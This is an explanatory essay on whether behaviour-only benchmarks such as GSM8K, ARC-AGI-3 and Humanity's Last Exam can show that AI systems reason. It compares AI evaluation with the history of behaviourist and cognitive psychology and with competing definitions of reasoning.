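# Whether behaviour-only benchmarks can measure complex reasoning in AI systems

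## What a behaviour-only benchmark is and what is inferred from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another, with their predecessors and with people. Most benchmarks are behaviour-only, meaning that the score depends only on a system's outputs and not on how the system produced them. Yet the results tend to be labelled as mental abilities. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's web page for one of the strongest models on sale, labels the score on a test called Humanity's Last Exam "Multidisciplinary reasoning". Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a score can show that a system reasons, or only that it answers correctly. The disagreement matters in practice because buyers, regulators and developers rely on scores to predict what a system will do in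 untested situations.

Most of the systems these benchmarks test are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes text as input and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it on a vast body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. To produce an answer, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Someone who knows all this still does not know whether the parameters encode a method for solving problems, a store of remembered answers, or a mixture of the two.

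A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write a chain of thought, or intermediate text, before its final answer. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that makes puzzle tests for AI, considers reasoning systems an advance on a par with the invention of large language models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports that on 100 Olympiad-level science problems, the older GPT-4o scored 12% and the reasoning model GPT-5.2 scored 77%. The two models differ in more than the chain of thought, however.

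Researchers had seen the effect earlier on a small scale. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters on school mathematics. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its working, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer. A likely reason is that a model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate results gives it more computation and something to build on. Researchers disagree about whether the written steps show how the model reached its answer.

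### From a word problem to a score

In the same paper, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the benchmark GSM8K, which became the standard test of school mathematics for language models. It contains about 8,500 word problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Every problem comes with a worked solution and a final answer, and the final answers form the answer key. About 7,500 problems are for training and 1,000 are for testing, so a model should not have seen the test problems before it is tested.

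*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints one of the training problems: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May; how many did she sell altogether? A testing program sends a problem like this to the model as text, called the prompt. The model replies with more text, perhaps working out that half of 48 is 24 and adding 24 to 48 to get 72. The program picks out the final number, compares it with the answer key, and gives a point only for an exact match. The percentage of problems the model gets right then goes into a table beside other models' scores.

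Other benchmarks score responses differently. Scale AI, which co-created Humanity's Last Exam, uses a second language model to extract the final answer from each response. In the research half of FrontierScience, an OpenAI benchmark, a model grades each response against a ten-point rubric. A rubric can give credit for good intermediate steps, but the grade is still based only on the text of the response.

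The program that marks the problem about Natalia's clips therefore can't distinguish between different ways of reaching 72. One system might halve and add. Another might have stored the answer after meeting the same problem in its training data. A third might have learned to multiply the first number by one and a half whenever the words "half as many" and "altogether" occur, which works here but would fail if the problem added that Natalia took ten clips back. All three would get the point. Cobbe and colleagues sorted model solutions by final answer to train a second model as a checker, and noted that some solutions reach the correct answer "using flawed reasoning".

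Correct reasoning can also be marked wrong, as with one of the three sample problems in Cobbe and colleagues' paper. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda, or 36 cans. Of the six people at her party, three drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That makes 22 cans, which leaves 14. The official solution adds a stray 3, making the total 25 and the answer 11. Because exact-match scoring checks only whether an answer agrees with the stored number, a system that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, while one that makes the same mistake or has memorised the key gets the point. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors, so faulty keys have little effect on total scores.

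Behaviour-only testing treats the model as a black box, meaning that testers study only its inputs and outputs, not the internal steps that turn one into the other. Very different systems can therefore get the same score. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their simplest training method that a model would need about 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Two years later *TinyGSM* (2023) described small models that passed 80%. The researchers used a larger model to generate many similar problems with solutions in Python, then trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on them, which raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a second small model, trained to pick the best of several attempts, raised accuracy above 80%. That score doesn't show whether the small models had learned to reason about quantities or had learned patterns common to this type of problem.

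### Three claims that rest on one number

Suppose a model scores 95% on GSM8K. People use that number to support three claims. The *result claim* is that the model answered 95% of these items correctly under the test conditions. The *generalisation claim* is that it will also answer similar items correctly under other conditions, such as with different wording, on a second attempt, or during a real job. The *reasoning claim* is that it got its answers by reasoning, which for now can mean working out what follows from what the problem states.

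These three claims do not imply one another. If a model had memorised the answer key, the result claim would be true and the other two false. A pocket calculator generalises to all sums that fit on its display, but few people would say that it reasons about them. A student who understands algebra can still drop a minus sign when tired, so reasoning does not guarantee consistent performance.

Examiners can infer human candidates' abilities from their marks without much risk. According to an essay from the University of Sydney (2026), a good mark on the bar exam predicts a competent lawyer because the understanding people need to pass carries over to the job. According to the essay, this justification does not extend to AI systems. The inference is safe for people because of background knowledge about them, such as the fact that they cannot memorise a large part of the internet. An examiner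 of machines has to replace that knowledge with evidence.

In a 2025 lecture, written up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complained that such evidence is usually missing. Researchers studying AI performance almost always report accuracy alone. They rarely check whether a system gives the same answer when the prompt is repeated, copes with changes that would not trouble a person, or does well on other tests of the same ability. These checks all bear on the generalisation claim. Researchers also rarely investigate how the system solves the tasks, though evidence of the mechanism could support the reasoning claim most directly. Mitchell adds that most AI benchmarks lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that the evidence does not support treating the score as a measure of the intended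 ability.

Apart from bookkeeping errors, almost nobody disputes the result claim. The generalisation claim is partly disputed. Models plainly handle a great deal of new material, but people disagree about how far this ability extends. The main disagreement is over the reasoning claim.

### Scores in late 2026

Sceptics can no longer simply point out that models do badly on hard tests, as they could for some years. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions from specialists in more than 100 subjects, and its makers removed every question that models could answer at the time. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the best score rose from 8.3% at the launch in January 2025 to 48.4% in February 2026, compared with roughly 90% for human experts in their own fields. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools.

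Scores rose faster in mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% for that model.

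The steepest rise came on ARC-AGI-3, whose items are small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* listed those two leading models at 0.43% and 0.18%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of the levels the model also needed fewer actions than the median person who had completed them.

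Several organisations pool the results of many tests into one number. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, second to Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI, a research group, merges benchmark scores into a single scale of what it calls "general capability". Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this scale. Anyone who calls the pooled number "capability" or "intelligence" is already inferring an ability from a record of answers.

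Even a claim about the result alone must state the test conditions. A harness is the software that passes messages between the model and the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, its best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize could not see the preserved reasoning, so the model was a black box to its testers. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

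It is less clear how well exam scores predict performance on other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. Office work makes demands that exam questions leave out, so this result does not refute the exam scores, but it does limit what can be predicted from them. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* similarly says that a high score on the exam would demonstrate "expert-level performance" on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest an ability to do independent research. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents 544 elementary prompts, one of which asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They test whether a model answers such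 prompts correctly every time, including in slight variations, whereas most benchmarks credit a single success.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The previous record was 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning and noted that the model had translated the games into algebraic notation. But Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of similar puzzle games, found a much smaller improvement over the earlier Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but acknowledges that his private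 test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Ning and ARC Prize both accept the 30.2% score but disagree about what produced it, and a more precise score would not settle that disagreement.

To learn a little more about how models reach their answers, Mitchell's group also asked them to state the rule behind each answer. In these simple puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to transform a new grid in the same way. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, against about 90% for people. In one case, OpenAI's o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to yield the right grid. A stated rule is also an output, so it is evidence of how a model solved a puzzle only to the extent that it accurately describes the process that produced the grid. Mitchell argues that the rules almost always matched the grids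 the models then produced, including the wrong ones.

### Behaviour, mechanism and experience

Mitchell's lecture also includes photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all apparently smiling. The baby is probably happy. The monkey's expression signifies terror. The robot's software has classified a human face and triggered a programmed sequence of motor movements. The behaviour is much the same in all three, but the mechanisms differ. Conscious experience, meaning whether anything is felt and what it is like, is separate from both. An engineer who knows the robot's program can say when it will smile next and why without addressing whether it feels anything.

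The claim that a system reasons is a claim about mechanism, or how the system gets from a problem to an answer. The dispute over whether benchmarks can measure reasoning therefore need not address consciousness. Two people can agree on what would count as evidence of reasoning even if one believes that a model reasons without feeling anything and the other takes no view on whether it feels.

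## What the behaviourists conceded about judgement and reasoning

Long before there were AI systems to test, psychologists could record what a person or an animal did, but not the steps that led to it. In the early twentieth century, many tried to close this gap between behaviour and mechanism through introspection, in which trained observers describe their own mental states. The American psychologist John B. Watson started behaviourism with *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913), which urged psychologists to abandon introspection. He complained that when an introspective experiment failed to replicate, psychologists blamed the observer's training, whereas a physicist would have checked the apparatus. He wanted psychology to predict and control behaviour, using the same methods for people as for animals.

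Behaviourists could study what a subject's correct answers depended on, as well as whether the answers were correct. Suppose an animal learns to approach a red light and avoid a green one. It might be responding to the colour or only to the brightness. Watson proposed control experiments to find out which. An experimenter could, for example, dim the red light and see whether the animal still chooses it. Both explanations predict the original choices, but they predict different choices once the brightness changes. A perturbation test of an AI system similarly changes the test items in controlled ways to see which features the answers depend on.

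### The concession of 1913

Watson thought behavioural methods would cover the senses and memory. He was less confident about "imagination, judgment, reasoning, and conception". He admitted that psychologists could not investigate all of these "by the behavior methods which are in use at the present time".

The rest of the passage shows that Watson expected better methods to open up more and more complex behaviour, so that sentence does not concede that behaviour can never reveal reasoning. He thought psychologists might as well set these topics aside until then, since introspection had got nowhere with them either. In a note at the end of the paper, he wrote that "there is no theoretical limitation of the behavior method". He did think that recording the tiny movements of the speech muscles might always remain difficult in practice.

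Watson believed that thinking consisted largely of movements of those muscles. On this hypothesis, a person who works something out silently is talking without making a sound. Thought would then be behaviour like any other, and a sensitive enough instrument could record it.

Watson also considered what would follow if the hypothesis were false. Most psychologists of the time held that thought consists of images arising in the brain. If they were right, Watson (1913) wrote in *Image and Affection in Behavior*, behaviourism would have "a serious limitation on the side of method". He imagined someone suggesting that he borrow a thousand dollars and go abroad for a year. Over the following days, an observer might notice that he ate less and smoked more, and might even measure a loss of coordination, but couldn't tell whether he was weighing up the trip or grieving over past sins. The behaviourist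 would have to settle for recording the suggestion and his eventual decision. Watson saw this as only part of what he wanted to know and was unwilling to accept it, so he denied that any thought process starts in the brain.

Watson's concession is therefore limited to the methods of 1913 only if thinking takes place in the muscles, an assumption psychologists have long since abandoned. Without it, his own argument leaves the behaviourist with only a partial account of reasoning, as a benchmark does for someone who treats a language model as a black box. However, Watson may have conceded too much. In his colour experiments, he inferred what an animal was responding to from its choices alone, and an experimenter can vary a reasoning problem in the same way. Watson also wanted far more data than a benchmark collects, since he would have counted a recording of the larynx as a record of behaviour.

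### Thinking aloud

Seven years later, in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, Watson (1920) no longer tied thinking so closely to the larynx. People who had lost their larynx could still think, and deaf people who signed seemed to think partly with their hands, so he now held that a person thinks with the whole body. He used "thinking" to mean all silent use of language, or of gestures that replace it, and divided it into three grades, which he admitted were guesses.

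The lowest grade is a kind of reciting that involves nothing new, as when someone answers 4 to "2 and 2" or 3 to "the square root of 9". In the middle grade the problem is familiar but rare, so the person has to try things out, perhaps one mathematical formula after another. In the highest grade the problem is new. Watson's example is a man who suddenly loses his job and fortune and has a few hours to decide what to do. Most of Watson's colleagues reserved the word "thinking" for this grade, but he saw no good reason to do so.

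How much new work a problem requires depends on the person's history as well as on the problem. Most adults can recite the square root of 9, but a child who has just learned what a square is has to work it out. Likewise, whether a GSM8K problem requires new work from a model depends on its training data.

To observe the highest grade of thinking, Watson asked people to think aloud. A colleague staying in the same apartment noticed a shallow nickel pan near a sink. It was about 12 inches by 20, on an adjustable stand, and one end curved inwards in a half circle. Watson asked him to work out its purpose aloud. The man said it looked a little like an invalid's table but would never hold a tray full of dishes. He wondered if the landlord was an inventor, then remembered that he was a bank porter. On the second evening Watson told him that the landlord's wife was a hairdresser. The next morning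 the man wondered whether the pan was for washing or weighing a baby, but remembered that the couple had no baby. He then realised that the curve would fit a customer's neck, with the hair going in the pan. He smiled, sighed and turned to something else, and Watson compared this to a rat finding the food in a maze.

An examiner who marked only the final answer would have recorded one success. The transcript also shows the dead ends, and that the man solved the problem only after Watson gave him the decisive clue. But it contains only what he said, so it does not establish whether silent thinking takes the same course. The same limit applies when a language model writes out its reasoning.

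E. B. Titchener, a leading introspective psychologist, had already challenged Watson on hidden thinking. In *On "Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It"* (1914), he asked how Watson would have "lighted on the idea of transforming thought into movement" if psychology had not already acquainted him with thought. On this account, the behaviourist takes a concept from introspection and then looks for a movement to match it. Titchener added that if the larynx did not show the right movements, the behaviourist would look elsewhere in the body. Watson's summary of the objection was less subtle: how can a behaviourist know that thinking exists if he cannot observe it? Titchener dated the first experiments on reasoning to 1908, so he also thought Watson had lost patience with the older psychology too soon.

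Watson replied that the behaviourist learns about hidden thinking by "logical inference". In his example, he hands a friend a gold cigarette case that opens by a secret spring, and says the friend may keep it if he can open it without force. The friend fumbles with it for two minutes and fails. Watson then leaves him alone in a room, and the friend comes out half an hour later with the case open and unmarked. It is reasonable to conclude that he kept trying much as before. In the same way, if someone sits still for an hour and then gives a full answer to a difficult question, Watson infers that silent speech filled the hour.

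The first inference is good because Watson had seen the friend at work, knew how people usually handle such objects, and could check the case for damage. The second is weaker, because a long silence followed by a good answer suggests that something happened but not that it resembled speech. Watson argued that silent speech was the simplest explanation. He also cited unpublished experiments by his colleague Karl Lashley, who recorded a subject's tongue movements while the subject whispered a sentence and then while the subject only thought it. The second trace was smaller but had the same shape. When the subject did other work in between, the traces no longer matched. Watson did not count this against his theory, since different muscle movements can produce the same word. But the experiment hardly tests the theory if a mismatch does not count against it. Titchener had predicted a move of this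 kind.

By 1920, the founder of behaviourism was openly inferring an unobserved process from observed behaviour. The remaining dispute was about how well the behaviour supported the inference.

### Tolman, Hull and Skinner

Later behaviourists disagreed about what to put between stimulus and response. Edward Tolman and Clark Hull used intervening variables, quantities that a theorist introduces to predict behaviour from observable conditions. An animal's hunger, for instance, could be a number calculated from the hours since its last meal.

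In 1948 Tolman described rats as forming "cognitive maps". In one of the experiments he discussed, rats learned to cross a circular arena and follow a path with several turns to a food box. The researchers then replaced the path with straight arms radiating from the arena, and some rats chose the arm that led to where the food had been. The usual explanation is that they had stored the layout and worked out a direct route. But Tyler Delmore (2025) points out in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that a visible light marked the goal in both stages, so a rat could have succeeded by walking towards it. Moving the light would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

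Delmore also doubts that Tolman meant the maps literally. Most historians treat the 1948 article as a break with behaviourism, yet in 1959 Tolman still described his inner variables as "merely an aid to thinking". Thomas Leahey's *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology* (1992) takes these variables to refer to real but unconscious mental states. Tolman's writing gives some support to both readings, since in 1948 he had placed something like a map in the rat's brain. Claims about AI can be ambiguous in the same way. Someone who says that a model "reasons" may be offering a convenient way to predict its answers, or may be describing what happens inside it. A high score can justify using the word to predict answers without showing that it describes the model's internal workings.

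Hull's concession was narrower. He accepted that a theory of behaviour needs terms for unobserved states, provided that they stand for something in the body. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), he treated "mind" as a hypothetical entity that people usually invoke to explain why behaviour suits its circumstances. According to Leahey, Hull's own intervening variables were placeholders for physiological processes. Delmore quotes Hull comparing the brain to an automatic switchboard that routes signals from the sense organs to the muscles.

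B. F. Skinner wanted no intervening variables, but he acknowledged private events, such as a toothache or a silent thought, which only the person who has them can observe. Historians disagree about how much he conceded by this. In *Beyond Behavior* (2026), which compares today's AI evaluation with behaviourist psychology, Amir Konigsberg writes that Skinner first judged private events unsuitable for scientific study and later accepted that they exist but denied that they explain anything. According to Leahey, Skinner brought consciousness into psychology because it can influence behaviour. On either account, Skinner accepted that people have silent thoughts. But he resisted explaining their behaviour by unobserved inner machinery.

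### Planned sequences and new sentences

Two arguments from the 1950s convinced many psychologists that they needed internal mechanisms to explain behaviour after all. One came from Lashley, whose tongue recordings Watson had cited. Watson had adopted William James's idea that a habit is a chain in which feedback from each movement triggers the next, and had applied it to thought. In 1951, as Konigsberg recounts, Lashley objected that a chain cannot explain a sentence or a musical phrase, because people plan the later parts before they carry out the earlier ones. A speaker who begins with "either" already intends to say "or" several words later. That plan must be held internally, and an observer who sees only the sequence of movements does not see it. Similarly, the sequence of tokens from a language model does not show whether the model selected a later word in advance.

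The linguist Noam Chomsky made the other argument in 1959, in a review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. Children produce and understand sentences they have never heard. They need little explicit teaching, and they arrive at the same grammar although they hear different speech. Chomsky argued that learned links between stimuli and responses could not account for this, so children must have internal rules for building sentences. Jean Berko had found something similar with single words the year before. She showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two of them, and children as young as four called them "wugs". Young children also say "goed" and "mouses", which they are unlikely to have copied from adults.

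The children in Berko's experiment had never heard "wugs", so they could not have been only repeating plurals they had stored. The experiment does not fully settle what they did instead, since they might have applied a rule for plurals or extended the pattern of "bug" and "rug" to a similar-sounding word. Invented items can show that an ability generalises without showing how it works. Berko's evidence was also entirely behavioural, as it consisted of what the children said.

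Leahey doubts that findings like these overthrew behaviourism. He thinks behaviourists never agreed on enough to have a single doctrine to overthrow, and in the early 1960s some of them were still successfully extending stimulus-response theory by adding hidden links between stimulus and response. Psychologists took their main new idea, that the mind processes information, from computer science. Leahey thinks the famous experiments mostly served to persuade others of a view the experimenters already held, and that talk of a revolution spread only after Thomas Kuhn published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. George Miller, a founder of cognitive psychology, recalled that his attack on the behaviourists in a 1963 talk at Oxford puzzled the audience, and that he later learned there were only three behaviourists in England, none of whom had attended.

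### A process inferred from response times

The change produced better ways of inferring a mechanism from behaviour. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings of three-dimensional objects built from blocks. Some pairs showed the same object at different angles, and in others the objects were mirror images of each other. People had to say whether the two objects were the same.

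The time they took rose in a straight line with the angle between the two objects, by about one second for every 60 degrees, so a difference of 180 degrees added about three seconds. The relationship was the same whether the rotation was in the plane of the page or in depth. Konigsberg explains that the angle should have made no difference if people had been comparing lists of features. The straight line suggests that they turned one object in their minds until it lined up with the other.

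Nobody could have discovered Shepard and Metzler's result from a table of right and wrong answers. But response times are also behavioural evidence, so the result counts only against relying on correctness alone. Watson had called the mental image the inner stronghold of introspective psychology. Shepard and Metzler brought it back into the laboratory without using introspection, through a timing method that the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders had described in 1868.

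The timing supports a process that passes through the intermediate angles, but it does not show how the mind stores the object. A program that stored the object as a list of coordinates and updated them in small, equal steps would produce the same straight line without containing anything like a picture. Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn proposed rival theories of mental images that both fitted the existing data. In 1978 John Anderson argued that in some cases behavioural data might never be enough to decide between such theories.

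George Sperling's 1960 experiment shows how an accurate score can still be a poor measure of what people have taken in. Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds, and people could name only four or five of them. He then used a tone, sounded after the letters had vanished, to indicate which row to report. If the tone came at once, people could name nearly every letter in that row, whichever row it was, so for a moment they must have had nearly all twelve available. This advantage shrank as he delayed the tone. It would have stayed the same if the memory were permanent, and there would have been no advantage if people had kept no memory of the letters. The results fitted a memory that holds almost everything but fades within a fraction of a second.

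### The parallel with AI evaluation

Konigsberg argues that AI evaluation is now where psychology was before such experiments. He says AI researchers inherited from Alan Turing's 1950 test the principle that behaviour is sufficient evidence of intelligence, which leaves them no way to ask how a system reaches its answers. In his view, researchers need to change what they accept as evidence, as psychologists did, because better benchmarks of the same kind will not help.

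The comparison fits the way benchmark scores are ordinarily used. Exact-match marking on GSM8K keeps about as much information as Shepard and Metzler would have had without their timings, which is too little to support the reasoning claim on its own. Konigsberg's remedy, taken from psychology, is also sensible. He wants researchers to set out the possible mechanisms, work out how each would fail, and test for those failures.

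Konigsberg is less consistent about what is wrong with behavioural evidence. When discussing mental rotation, he says a purely behavioural account records only whether the response was correct. He also treats experiments that add an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem as going beyond the behavioural framework. Yet later in the paper he lists response-time studies and error analysis among psychology's "behavioral paradigms". The experiments with altered problems still measure only answers. If they help to distinguish reasoning from memory, a well-designed behaviour-only benchmark can do some of what he says no such benchmark can. If "behavioural" means only whether answers are correct, his conclusion is right but much narrower, namely that accuracy on one set of items does not identify a mechanism.

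Konigsberg writes that behaviourism made questions about internal processes impossible to ask, but the history does not fully support this. Watson asked whether animals respond to colour or brightness and had a colleague think aloud for days, while Hull and Tolman relied on unobserved variables in their theories. AI researchers are free to ask such questions too. Mitchell complains that they rarely look beyond accuracy, but that is a habit, and the field of interpretability studies what happens inside models. Konigsberg recommends this work but argues that evaluators do not treat it as relevant when they call a model intelligent. That is a fair criticism of many published scores, but evaluators could address it by changing their habits, without a new theory of evidence.

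Konigsberg answers critics who find the analogy strained by saying that he is comparing two ways of studying things, not human minds with machines. The differences between minds and machines still affect which methods carry over. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a one-token answer to Shepard and Metzler's question would take no longer at a larger angle, whatever the model was doing internally. A reasoning model can write a longer chain of thought for a harder problem, so the number of tokens might replace response time as a measure, but only if those tokens contribute to the answer. Researchers with full access to a model can also record its internal activity in more detail than anyone can record a living brain, or than Watson could record a larynx.

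Patterns of failure also need interpreting. Konigsberg suggests comparing problems with a familiar structure but new content to problems with a new structure but familiar content. He predicts that a system that reasons by combining principles will find the first kind easy and struggle with the second, while one that memorises will show the opposite pattern. The prediction about memorising is doubtful, since a system that had stored whole problems should do badly on both. Claude Opus 5's results on Guanghan Ning's private puzzle games roughly fit the other prediction, so they look like reasoning by Konigsberg's criterion, but Ning thought they fitted training on similar games.

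Konigsberg also notes that psychologists on both sides of the old dispute were studying people. Everyone accepted that people had internal processes of the relevant kind, and the dispute was about whether science could investigate those processes. With an AI system, by contrast, it is an open question whether any of its internal processes amount to reasoning. A complete record of a model's mechanism would not answer that question until researchers had said what reasoning is.

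## What counts as reasoning, judgement and grasp of a concept

Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%, and two students have to work out the overall change. Asha starts from 100, adds 20% to get 120, takes 20% off that to get 96, and answers that the price has fallen by 4%. Ben remembers from an old worksheet that in problems like this you square the percentage and divide by 100, which also gives 4. An examiner who marks only final answers gives each a point.

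Whether both students reasoned depends on how reasoning is defined. An *outcome definition* treats it as the ability to solve new problems of some kind, by any method. A *process definition* treats it as reaching an answer through steps of the right sort, such as deriving it from the facts in the problem. The process definition separates Asha from Ben on this problem. Ben's rule works for every equal rise and cut. For 30% it gives 9, and the price does go from 100 to 91. Both students can therefore reason about problems of that kind under the outcome definition. It separates them only if the kind is broad enough to include problems such as a 20% rise followed by a 10% cut, where Asha gets 108 and Ben has no rule to apply.

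Under the outcome definition, a behaviour-only benchmark can measure reasoning, provided that its items are new to the system and cover the whole kind of problem being tested. Saying that the system reasons then means only that it generalises across problems of that kind. The drawback is that, by this definition, a pocket calculator reasons about arithmetic. Under a process definition, a score can only be evidence of reasoning, though it may be good evidence. For example, Ben's answer to the problem with unequal percentages reveals his method even if nobody watches him work.

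### Reasoning as search

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose defining reasoning as the process of searching for a connection between the concepts in a question and those in its answer, by way of intermediate concepts. They find the same idea in John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it must bring in others to discover whether they agree.

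They also state the definition formally. A system starts from an input x. A first step, f1, turns x into a state s1, a second step turns s1 into s2, and so on. After each step, the system checks whether the current state meets a stopping condition and halts if it does. The system must choose each step based on the state it has reached, and the number of steps must depend on the states it reaches along the way, so taking several steps is not enough.

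Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two other ways of getting an answer right, memorisation and comprehension. Memorisation is the near-exact reproduction of text the system has already seen. Their example is a multiple-choice question on the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could derive the answer, "appeal to ignorance", from the question. Comprehension, in their sense, is an association that survives rewording but involves no chain of steps. In one question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. They think reasoning is necessary for a question about a study in which a special programme for young children improved their later success at school. The solver has to find the flaw in concluding that every child would benefit, which requires trying the options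 against the argument. The right option is that the investigators had unknowingly included many children with other earlier schooling.

Ben's rule is comprehension in this sense. But on a strict reading Asha did not reason either, since she did two operations in an order she already knew. She would have been searching if she had first added 20 and subtracted 20, noticed that the second 20% applies to a larger amount, and started again. The definition therefore excludes routine derivations that most people would call reasoning. It may also include too much. Nwadike and colleagues give looking for a file on a computer as an example of search, and a simple program can open a folder, use its contents to select where to look next, and stop when it finds the file. Their definition excludes this program only if the program does not work with concepts, which raises the question of what it means to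 have a concept.

Some researchers want a stricter process definition, under which a system reasons only if it has an internal model of the world that it can use to simulate what would happen. Nwadike and colleagues reply that this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Mathematics and logic puzzles have explicit rules, so a system can reason about them without knowing how objects fall.

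The definition matters for language models because they do a roughly fixed amount of computation per token. This computation, called a forward pass, runs through the same number of layers for easy and hard questions. A single pass can apply a fixed series of operations, but it cannot keep going until some condition is met. Nwadike and colleagues draw on work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that a single pass is equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth. Researchers do not expect such circuits to solve, in general, problems that need more successive steps as the input gets longer. Writing intermediate text removes this limit because each new token starts another pass. In an idealised setting, a model that writes t tokens can imitate any computation of t steps.

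This argument rules out unlimited search within one pass, but not short searches. A network with dozens of layers might complete a five-step search, and GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps. A correct one-token answer is therefore compatible with reasoning even in this demanding sense. A behaviour-only experiment can check one prediction of this argument. If a model must answer immediately and is searching within a single pass, its accuracy should fall sharply once the problems need more steps than one pass allows. If accuracy holds up however long the problems become, the model is probably using a shortcut.

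Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can go on unseen, as Stephen Hawking's did when he could not speak. They want evaluators to score a model's written steps because those are easier to inspect than its internal activity.

On their definition, as with Watson's grades of thinking, whether an item requires reasoning depends on what the system has met before. A model that has seen three problems like those in GSM8K may have to search for the solution to a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by following a familiar pattern. Under the outcome definition, the two models count the same if both solve new problems, and the heavily drilled model ranks higher if it makes fewer mistakes.

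### Judgement without an answer key

Judgement means weighing evidence that does not settle a question, when no answer key exists. A benchmark needs something to score answers against, so its makers have to choose a substitute for the key, and that choice effectively defines good judgement.

One substitute is expert opinion. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the home-page text of 2,286 English-language news sites. They asked the models whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable", and compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, an organisation that assesses sites on matters such as factual accuracy and transparency. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considered unreliable. They did worse on the sites it considered reliable, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick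 35%. The models wrongly rejected right-leaning sites more often than others.

To look for signs of how the models decided, the team then gave them only a site's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could do most of the task without reading the site, presumably because their training data included information about it.

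In a second experiment, 50 Italian-speaking volunteers with no training in assessing sources followed the same procedure as programs built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at a site's home page and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that both groups assessed, the programs identified every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable but did poorly on the reliable ones. The volunteers' verdicts bore no clear relation to NewsGuard's, and the programs rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers trusted. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. Among the other criteria, the programs gave more weight to openness about who owns a site, which the volunteers rarely chose, and the volunteers gave more to manipulative language and professional writing.

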